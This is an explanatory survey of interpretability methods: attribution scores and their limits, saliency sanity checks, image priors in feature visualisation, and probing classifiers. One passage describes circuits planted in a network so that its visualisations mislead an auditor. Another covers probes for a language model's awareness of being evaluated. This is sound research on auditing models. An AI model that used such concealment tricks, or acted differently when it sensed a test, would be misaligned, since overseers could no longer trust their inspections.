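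Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. They tested this on a network that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when unimportant features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when noise was added instead. Picard and colleagues later found in tests on images that the best method also depended on how the inputs were changed.

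Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by checking whether they return the model's weights when the model is linear. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other methods return each weight multiplied by its input, so they recommend the first group or a modified version of integrated gradients. The check is useful for someone who wants to know the slopes, but a person asking how much their income added to a credit score needs the weight multiplied by the input, and methods that return this product fail the check. The framework also leaves out several well-known methods, including guided backpropagation and GradCAM.

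### The randomisation tests of 2018

For years researchers judged saliency maps largely by eye, and a map that outlined the bird in a photograph seemed to be working. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the maps by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. They did this to Inception v3, an image classifier, block by block in 17 steps, starting at the output. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using measures of visual similarity and the correlation between the two rankings of the pixels. They also ran the test on smaller networks.

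The plain gradient and GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, changed as the model's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its maps, and those from its combination with GradCAM, did not change even when all the learned weights had been randomised. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. The bird in the image stayed visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the ranking of inputs by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once.

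In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input both multiply something by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), so the image is visible in the map whatever the other factor is. Edges in the map also have another source, which Adebayo and colleagues worked out for a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Nine filter positions cover each interior pixel, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights that the active positions apply to it. In an evenly coloured area, the nine positions are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the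 same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient differs. This happens with almost any filter weights, including random ones, so the outline in the map comes from the architecture and the image.

Two papers from 2021 complicated the verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* confirmed that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomised weights, but found that results can depend on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* raised a more serious objection, that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Its maps highlighted the object each network needed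 and looked different from those of a random network.

The objection seems right. When a photograph contains one prominent object, an accurate map looks much like an outline of the object, so similar maps before and after randomising the weights don't prove that a method always ignores them. The 2018 result still holds for photographs of one prominent object, which were mostly what people used these maps on.

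### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has these premises:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
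- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, which must include ones that behave as desired near the input and follow straight pieces elsewhere.

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" shows that attribution scores can be unreliable guides to how a model behaves near a given input. The result applies when the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of their scores, and the model class is sufficiently flexible. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first two conditions, and ordinary neural networks generally meet the third. Any local behaviour can then occur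 with any score, so a test that relies on the score alone can't guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing.

For a function f of one input, with a baseline of 0 and an input value of 2, completeness requires the score to be f(2) − f(0). This score is 1 for x/2, which is rising at 2, and for 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat there. It is also 1 for a function that rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 for every further unit of x. A loan applicant who saw only the score could not tell whether to raise x, lower it or leave it alone.

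The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested how well the methods predict whether a small change to one feature affects the output, and which direction of change raises it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image result deserves less weight because the tests concerned single pixels, which few users care about.

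*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the theorem too broadly when it says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, and its scores still validly divide the difference from the baseline. Gradients still describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, and a linear model poses no problem. One can also run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

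*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a compatible result by examining how many candidate functions an explanation rules out. Common explanations are uninformative under weak assumptions about the model, but become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that some nearly duplicate others. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features.

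### When methods disagree

Users of these methods regularly see the differences. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists described disagreement as different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. Almost all said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and found frequent disagreement across model types. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

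In the table of methods, every method that measures contributions from zero gives both inputs a score of 3 on the function without an interaction. These methods' scores differ only on the product. If such methods share a baseline and still disagree by more than sampling noise, the model must be non-linear somewhere between the baseline and the input. A user can then test for an interaction directly by removing the inputs one at a time and together. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is linear, because integrated gradients and KernelSHAP also agree on the product.

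In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) fault the field for developing methods before settling their aims. They used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as containing a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Its answers matched the team's own in 88% of 25 spot checks. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who together used 16 attribution techniques. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Still, 44% said that explanations had helped significantly, though people who found them useful may have been more likely to respond.

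One objection is that deep learning also advanced through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions visibly improved, and explanation research has none. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), a blog post about the paper, Srinivas hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-classification contest that computer vision researchers used to measure progress. A single contest for attribution would be hard to design fairly, because the no free lunch theorem, which Srinivas co-authored, implies that any contest must fix a neighbourhood and will favour the methods that fit it. Separate contests for separate uses, such as finding a watermark or advising a loan applicant, would avoid this problem.

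## Image priors in feature visualisation

Whereas attribution divides up the credit for one prediction on a given input, feature visualisation starts from a unit and produces an image that activates it strongly. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel used a slower version of this idea. They showed a cat different images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for edges at certain orientations. They had to guess which images to try, but with an artificial network an analyst can compute how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation and use that to build the image.

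### The objective and its penalty

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this technique, activation maximisation, in 2009. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the procedure. It starts from an image of random noise and repeats one step,

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε × ∂a/∂x_t

where a is the unit's activation and ε is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. The search stops after a set number of steps, or once the activation is high enough.

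The result is usually noise that nobody can interpret. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural, and maximise

a(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the same image also maximises exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as a prior, a statement of how plausible each image is before anyone looks at the network. Leaving out the penalty amounts to treating all images as equally likely. Penalising the squared pixel values amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the average image.

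A two-pixel example shows how a prior changes the image. Suppose a unit's activation is 3x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are neighbouring pixels. Without a penalty there is no best image, because brighter pixels always raise the activation. Subtracting ½(x1² + x2²) makes (3, 1) the best image, which matches the unit's weights exactly. Also subtracting (μ/2)(x1 − x2)², which penalises differences between neighbours, changes the best image to (2.33, 1.67) for μ = 1 and (2.05, 1.95) for μ = 10. For a different unit, with activation 2x1 + 2x2, the best image is (2, 2) for every μ. Under strong smoothing the two units therefore have almost the same image, although the first gives the left pixel three times as much weight as the right one.

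### From noise to smooth pictures

When Nguyen and colleagues searched without a penalty for an image that activates the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier, they got coloured static that the network confidently labelled a bell pepper. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces part of this static to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. It also relates the static to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer.

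The static that appears when the search has no image prior reflects fewer of the analyst's assumptions than any other visualisation, and the unit really does respond to it. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) nevertheless restricts the search to natural-looking images, because people apply these networks to natural images and have little interest in how they respond to others. That is a good reason for someone studying how a classifier handles photographs, but a poor one for someone studying how an attacker could fool it.

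Their main penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [ (right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)² ]^(β/2)

This removes the static, but it also discourages real edges and fine textures, so a smooth picture may come from a unit that responds to smooth things or from the penalty. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from a layer's activations, setting the penalty's exponent β to 1 left isolated spikes, while 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but blurred the image. Exponents below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better but make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on 2, so they chose this part of their "natural image prior" for how the pictures looked, even though it matched those statistics less well.

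Another approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, which maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions. Patterns that activate the unit only at one exact position cancel out. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that even small random shifts gave larger and crisper shapes for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. But if a unit did depend on exact position, the picture would instead show other patterns that activate it even when shifted.

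The search procedure can also favour some images over others without any penalty. Olah and colleagues describe an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier representation) and rescale them so that the search takes larger steps in the low-frequency waves. This doesn't move the maxima, but it changes which of the many maxima the search reaches. The starting image also affects which one it reaches. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises SAE latents in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It first generates an image with the latent's dictionary vector added to the model's activations, then starts the optimisation from that image. The search tends to settle at a nearby maximum, so the final image keeps some of the starting image's content.

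### Fixing the frequencies

These methods work much worse on newer, deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, averaged the frequencies in visualisations of all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer. The images made with the 2017 Fourier method had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do, a problem that did not occur with older networks such as VGG.

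Their alternative, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) from its phase (where its crests fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over the ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. This choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes removes the need to tune λ and gives every image produced during optimisation the frequency content of an average photograph.

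Fel and colleagues present MACO as a way to avoid the bias of a learned image model. It assumes much less than such a model does, but it still spreads an image's energy over all frequencies, as in natural images. If a unit responds best to a plain field of fine stripes, MACO can't produce that image, because stripes concentrate the energy in a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues accept that showing what a network has learned, including misleading cues, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

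Its own measurements show that natural-looking images can be far from the ones that activate an output most. On the transformer FlexiViT, the full method produced images with an average class output of 5.12. Removing the random crops, the added noise and a transparency mask (which itself made little difference) raised the output to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs of the class.

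### Generators and diffusion models

A stronger prior comes from a network that has learned to produce realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues optimise a code h, the 4,096 numbers that a generator G takes as input, to maximise a(G(h)) − R(h). The method can therefore only return images that G can produce.

Earlier pictures for "bell pepper", made with smoothing, often contained pieces of pepper scattered across the image, which raised the question of whether the network had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. A generator solves the scattering by producing images with a realistic overall structure, but it learned that structure from photographs, so a picture of a whole pepper doesn't help to answer the question. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a visual feature could come from the prior, the network or both.

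They also have evidence that a generator does not always impose its own prior. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the visualisations reproduced the wrong colours. The prior was flexible enough to reveal this fault, which accuracy scores might have missed. However, swapping colours is a simple change to the whole image, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the generator adds a body when visualising a unit that responds only to heads.

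In *I know it when I see it*, Offert (2017) calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation", because it expresses the network's internal states in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the results. One of Offert's examples is a project by Gabriel Goh that used a generator to visualise Yahoo's classifier for pornographic images. The "least pornographic" pictures showed hills and streams, and Goh concluded that the training data had probably included landscapes as negative examples. That seems plausible, but the generator could also have contributed to the result if it draws landscapes easily.

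*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words instead. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draws the sentence, and the classifier's response to the drawing guides the choice of new words. Another model captions the images and writes a report about the classifier. The output is very easy to read. For one network's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features showed a sled. An existing set of annotations had already marked all five features as spurious, so this finding does not rest on the generated pictures alone.

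Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether the added models distort the results. They started the search with misleading words, such as "lion" when the class was "tiger", and it still found features relevant to the class. They also added the main visual cue from each written report to the prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. These are useful checks for errors caused by misleading starting words or invented cues, but they do not reveal properties that Stable Diffusion rarely draws or that a short phrase can't describe.

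Another of their comparisons suggests that the search is most useful when the right words for the prompt are not obvious. For 15 classes whose features the annotations mark as spurious, an average of 63 in 100 images generated with the search activated the class, compared with 43 when the prompt was only the class name. For 15 classes with features that belong to the object, the figures were 88 and 86. The diffusion model could already draw these classes from their names, and the classifier's guidance changed little.

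### Sampling around a natural distribution

Zhou and colleagues object to looking for a single best image at all. The image with the highest score can be very unlike the typical images that activate a unit. They propose describing a unit or latent by a whole distribution q of images, which should stay as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images while reaching a chosen average activation m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The closest distribution is

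q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βs(x))

where s is the activation and β is just large enough to reach m. Suppose 90% of natural images are empty scenes with activation 0, 9% show dogs with activation 1, and 1% show dogs in sweaters with activation 2. If β multiplies an image's weight by 10 for each unit of activation, the new shares are about 32%, 32% and 36%. Pure activation maximisation would return only dogs in sweaters.

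Because p is unknown, Zhou and colleagues substitute a diffusion model and push each step of the image generation towards higher activation. If that model generated dogs in sweaters half as often as they occur, and empty scenes correspondingly more often, the sweaters' share in the example would fall from 36% to 22%. The formula makes the prior explicit, but the explanation still depends on it, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the model being explained but looks unnatural.

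Zhou and colleagues compared their method with MACO and an earlier prompt-based method on 100 latents from DINOv3, a recent vision model, at similar levels of activation. Four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the prompt-based method. The researchers did not test whether the perceived meanings predicted when the latents would activate.

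In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues generated images for one latent while steering them more and more strongly towards a fixed text prompt. The activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images changed to quite different subjects. The researchers use this result to criticise methods that work through text. It also means that very different images can activate a latent about equally, in which case the prior determines which of them a person sees.

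### Units with arbitrary pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's visualisation could be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They built a circuit of six units into Inception-V1, an image classifier. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from any stage of the visualisation process. The other three compute

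B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is larger than any activation of D or F. On a photograph E is 1, so B is zero, C equals F, and A responds to feathers. During visualisation E is 0, so C is zero, B equals D, and the optimiser draws a doughnut for unit A.

The trick works because visualisations look so unlike photographs that E could tell them apart with 99.49% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit to shuffle the visualisations of every unit in the last layer. In another version they replaced a visualisation with the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (how often its first guess is right) fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, and its top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. The altered network also gave the same answer as the original on 98.62% of images from a data set that shares no classes with ImageNet.

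Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. In one layer of a different network, ResNet-50, they paired each existing unit with a silent unit whose bias is so negative that it outputs exactly zero for natural images. The extreme activations reached during visualisation overcome this bias, and the silent unit then determines the visualisation. All 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualisations afterwards, and neither top-1 nor top-5 accuracy changed.

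Both methods require someone to modify the network, so they don't show that ordinary visualisations are wrong. But they do show that visualisations alone aren't enough to audit a model whose developer may have something to hide. An auditor could defeat a particular trick, for example by optimising images for moderate activations instead of the maximum, but the developer could then design another.

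### Visualisations in unmodified networks

Geirhos and colleagues then examined an unaltered Inception-V1. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with the 2017 method, and computed the rank correlation between the activations for visualisations and photographs at each layer. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

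For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0. In those layers' activations, a picture of a cat made from the "cat" output was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliar images in general do not produce such a large gap. Except in the last few layers, photographs from two other data sets, one containing only new classes, resembled others of their own class much more than the visualisations resembled photographs.

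Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports this for the images they tested, but not yet for every unit, network or prior, because they tested only output units in one network with one visualisation method. Visualisations made with a stronger prior might well score higher, but a high score would not prove much either. As they point out, if a unit responds to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture would pass the test and still mislead people into thinking the unit responds to the cow.

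They also proved a theorem about what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. In the theorem, a unit is a function f from images, with every pixel between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both activations, and then predicts f for other images. A guess halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the difference between them.

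By the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee anything better if the user knows only that f is a neural network, or even that it is piecewise linear or never decreases as pixels get brighter. For every such f there is another function of the same kind with the same visualisation, on which the prediction is off by at least half the range. For example, one unit might stay near 0 until a single pixel reaches 0.9 and then climb to 1, while another climbs almost to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.1. Both have their minimum when the pixel is at 0 and their maximum when it is at 1, but when it is at 0.5 the first unit is near 0 and the second is near 1.

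A companion result shows that the user can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that f is linear is not enough if there are two or more pixels. The functions x1 and 1 − x2 both reach a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. The user can make the prediction if they know that f is constant or is a linear function of a single pixel, and in some cases if they know that f changes slowly enough.

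These are worst cases, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces them. The functions in the proof are simple, so one can't dismiss them as oddities. But people use other knowledge when they interpret units, and training on photographs may favour units for which their guesses work, though this has to be tested empirically.

### Causes, correlates and what people learn

The best argument for synthetic images is that photographs mix what activates a unit with what merely accompanies it. If all the photographs that activate a unit show a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird, the branch or both. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates the cause from what accompanies it, because it adds only what raises the activation.

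That argument holds best when the prior is weak. A generator trained on photographs has learned to associate birds with branches, so it may draw both when the unit responds to only one. Olah and colleagues warn that stronger regularisation gives more realistic images but risks misleading correlations. The argument is therefore weakest for the images that people find easiest to read.

Even with a weak prior, a single visualisation can mislead. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose visualisation suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When they generated several images that differed from each other, some had no eyes, but all shared a furry texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur. Requiring variety can also add unrelated details, including eyes.

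Human studies have tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what activates a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people either synthetic images or photographs that strongly activate a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

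The 82% result shows that the pictures carry real information. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows people to guess well for particular units. However, the task was easier than predicting the response to an ordinary image, because one of the two new photographs always activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. Photographs used as explanations also had an advantage because they resembled the test images.

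A fairer test of the argument about causes is to hide different parts of the same photograph and have people judge which version activates the unit more. Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a study in 2021 and, as quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, found no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with 174 people and three networks. Participants who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than those who saw images from the 2017 method. The group who saw the 2017 method's images did not do significantly better than people given no images. The choice of prior can therefore determine whether a visualisation helps people, at least for the output units in that study.

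A visualisation shows that a particular image produces a particular activation, which anyone can check by running the network. It does not establish that the unit detects what the image shows, because other images may activate the unit as strongly and the prior may have supplied part of the content. Features missing from the image may also still affect the unit's activation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, which seems about right.

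Nguyen and colleagues give a good example of this further work. They looked for images that would make a captioning network write that a bird was sitting on a branch, and got branches without birds. This alone could have been a quirk of the generator, so they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch and ran the network on the result, and the caption still mentioned a bird.

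## What a probe can and cannot find

Probing starts from a property that the analyst has chosen and labelled, whereas feature visualisation starts from a unit and leaves a person to work out what it responds to. If a probe predicts the labels well on new examples, the analyst usually concludes that the probed layer represents the property.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the classifier and its data as well as on the network. The analyst chooses the property and its labels, the family of classifiers, and the training examples before seeing any result.

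### Four points and three choices

Suppose a layer has two units, h1 and h2, and four equally common activations: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The property to detect is whether the two signs agree, which is true only of the first two points. A linear probe classifies a point as having the property when w1·h1 + w2·h2 + b is positive. Classifying the first two points correctly requires w1 + w2 + b > 0 and −w1 − w2 + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. Classifying the other two correctly requires w1 − w2 + b ≤ 0 and −w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which gives b ≤ 0. These conditions contradict each other, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly, for example by detecting the property only when h1 + h2 is more than 1. A probe given the product h1 × h2 can classify all four correctly, because the product is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they don't.

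A probe's result depends just as much on which property the analyst chooses. A linear probe on the same layer would have scored 100% at predicting whether h1 is positive.

Now suppose all the training examples have h1 = 1. A linear probe can get every training example right by answering yes whenever h2 is positive, but it will get both remaining points wrong. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this kind of failure with a shape probe that they train on red objects and test on blue ones. Their theory predicts the error from the angle between the direction that separates the shapes among red objects and the direction that separates them among blue objects. The smaller the angle, the better the probe transfers. In the four-point example, the direction from "no" to "yes" is (0, 2) when h1 = 1 and (0, −2) when h1 = −1, so the two directions are opposite.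 Yang and colleagues also found that removing a nonlinearity reduced the angle between such directions in two models, DINOv3 and Gemma 4, and made linear probes transfer better.

Probes for "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, have run into the same problem. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions, which have a rigid format such as multiple choice, and on ordinary chat messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote ordinary user requests in benchmark format. The probe classed 94.5% of these requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. When Devbunova added both kinds of prompt to the training data, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2% and the probe classed every conversational test prompt correctly.

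Devbunova's conclusion that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept seems too strong. The test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. It also classed none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although researchers built both to test model safety.

### The argument for the strongest probe

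If a stronger classifier finds a property that a weaker one misses, it seems sensible to use the strongest available. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defend this advice and then follow it to an awkward conclusion. Their argument has four premises:

- Probing a layer means measuring the mutual information between its activations R and the property T, which is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the activation.
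- A real probe can underestimate this quantity but not overestimate it (apart from sampling noise), because its errors add to the remaining uncertainty. The best estimate therefore comes from the probe that predicts best, however complex it is.
- Processing cannot add information. The network computes its activations from the sentence S, so they can't contain more information about T than S does.
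- A network such as BERT, an early transformer language model, never gives two different sentences exactly the same activations. In principle one could recover the sentence from them, so the network has lost nothing.

The last two premises together give I(T; R) = I(T; S). A perfect probe would therefore return the same number for any layer that loses no information, and that number would describe the language rather than the network.

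In the four-point example, the property holds half the time, so H(T) is 1 bit. The activation determines the property, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. A linear probe trained in the standard way ends up with zero weights and gives every point a 50% chance, so its estimate is 0 bits. A probe given the product of the activation's two numbers recovers the full 1 bit. But if the network's raw input had been the same two numbers, that probe would have recovered 1 bit from the input too.

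The reasoning is valid, and the fourth premise is plausible for numbers of unlimited precision. The first premise is more doubtful, because mutual information counts two activations as different even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place, and no later layer is likely to use so small a difference.

The paper's own experiments also suggest that real probes measure something else. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT did better in only five. In the others the estimated gain was zero or negative, though the theory rules out a negative gain for perfect probes. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the probes from limited data. They accept that a network may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease.

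### The argument for simple probes

A network's later layers can't extract everything a perfect probe could, but each one starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so anything a linear probe can extract is available to the next layer in one step. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) quotes a related argument from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. A classifying network ends in a linear classifier, so the layers before it have to arrange the information in a form that such a classifier can easily use.

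This is a good reason to use linear probes on the final layer, but a weaker reason to use them on middle layers. In the four-point example, a next layer with two units can compute ReLU(h1 + h2) and ReLU(−h1 − h2). Their sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't, so one more layer can make agreement linearly readable. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the network can't use the property.

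Judging representations by only the simplest probes gives absurd results. *Pareto Probing* reports that these probes did best on one-hot codes, lists of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the word. By that standard, one-hot codes and even random vectors would almost always contain more grammar than BERT.

The paper proposes training many probes and plotting the accuracy of each against its complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form a curve, called the Pareto frontier, and the analyst compares whole curves for different representations. This avoids choosing a single level of complexity, but the analyst still has to define complexity. The paper uses several definitions, including the size of the probe's weights and how well the probe memorises shuffled labels. BERT's advantage over context-free vectors was small on simple labelling tasks and became wide only on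 full dependency parsing, which means working out the grammatical links between all the words of a sentence. Much therefore depended on the property, whatever the probe. (Researchers face the same trade-off between power and simplicity when they choose alignment maps.)

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may do well because it has memorised the labels of individual words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. Since the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

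Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is the usual way to restrain a probe, slightly reduced selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1.

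ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

In their information-theoretic paper, Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation without good reason, since knowing a language involves remembering many individual words. The objection matters for *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 language models for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and for its inflection, such as tense or number. In English, linear probes for the base form scored 80% to 100% in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero, compared with 40 to 60 points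 for inflection. Li and Subramani conclude that the high scores for base forms mostly reflect surface correlations. But a word's spelling nearly always determines its base form, so the real task, like the control task, consists largely of learning individual words. We would therefore expect low selectivity however the model stores base forms.

A more basic objection is that accuracy on random tags, which the control task attributes to the probe alone, also depends on the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. If the memorising depended only on the probe, the scores on random tags should have been about the same for both. With random weights, a linear probe's score fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and that of a probe with a hidden layer fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

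A third method, prompting, trains no separate classifier. It adds a learned prefix to the text and has GPT-2 itself predict the tag. Prompting looks like the worst of the three methods when judged by selectivity on the trained network, where it scored 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the hidden-layer probe and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it looks like the best when the control is a random network, because there it scored just 13.1% on the real tags, hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8% and the hidden-layer probe 47.9%.

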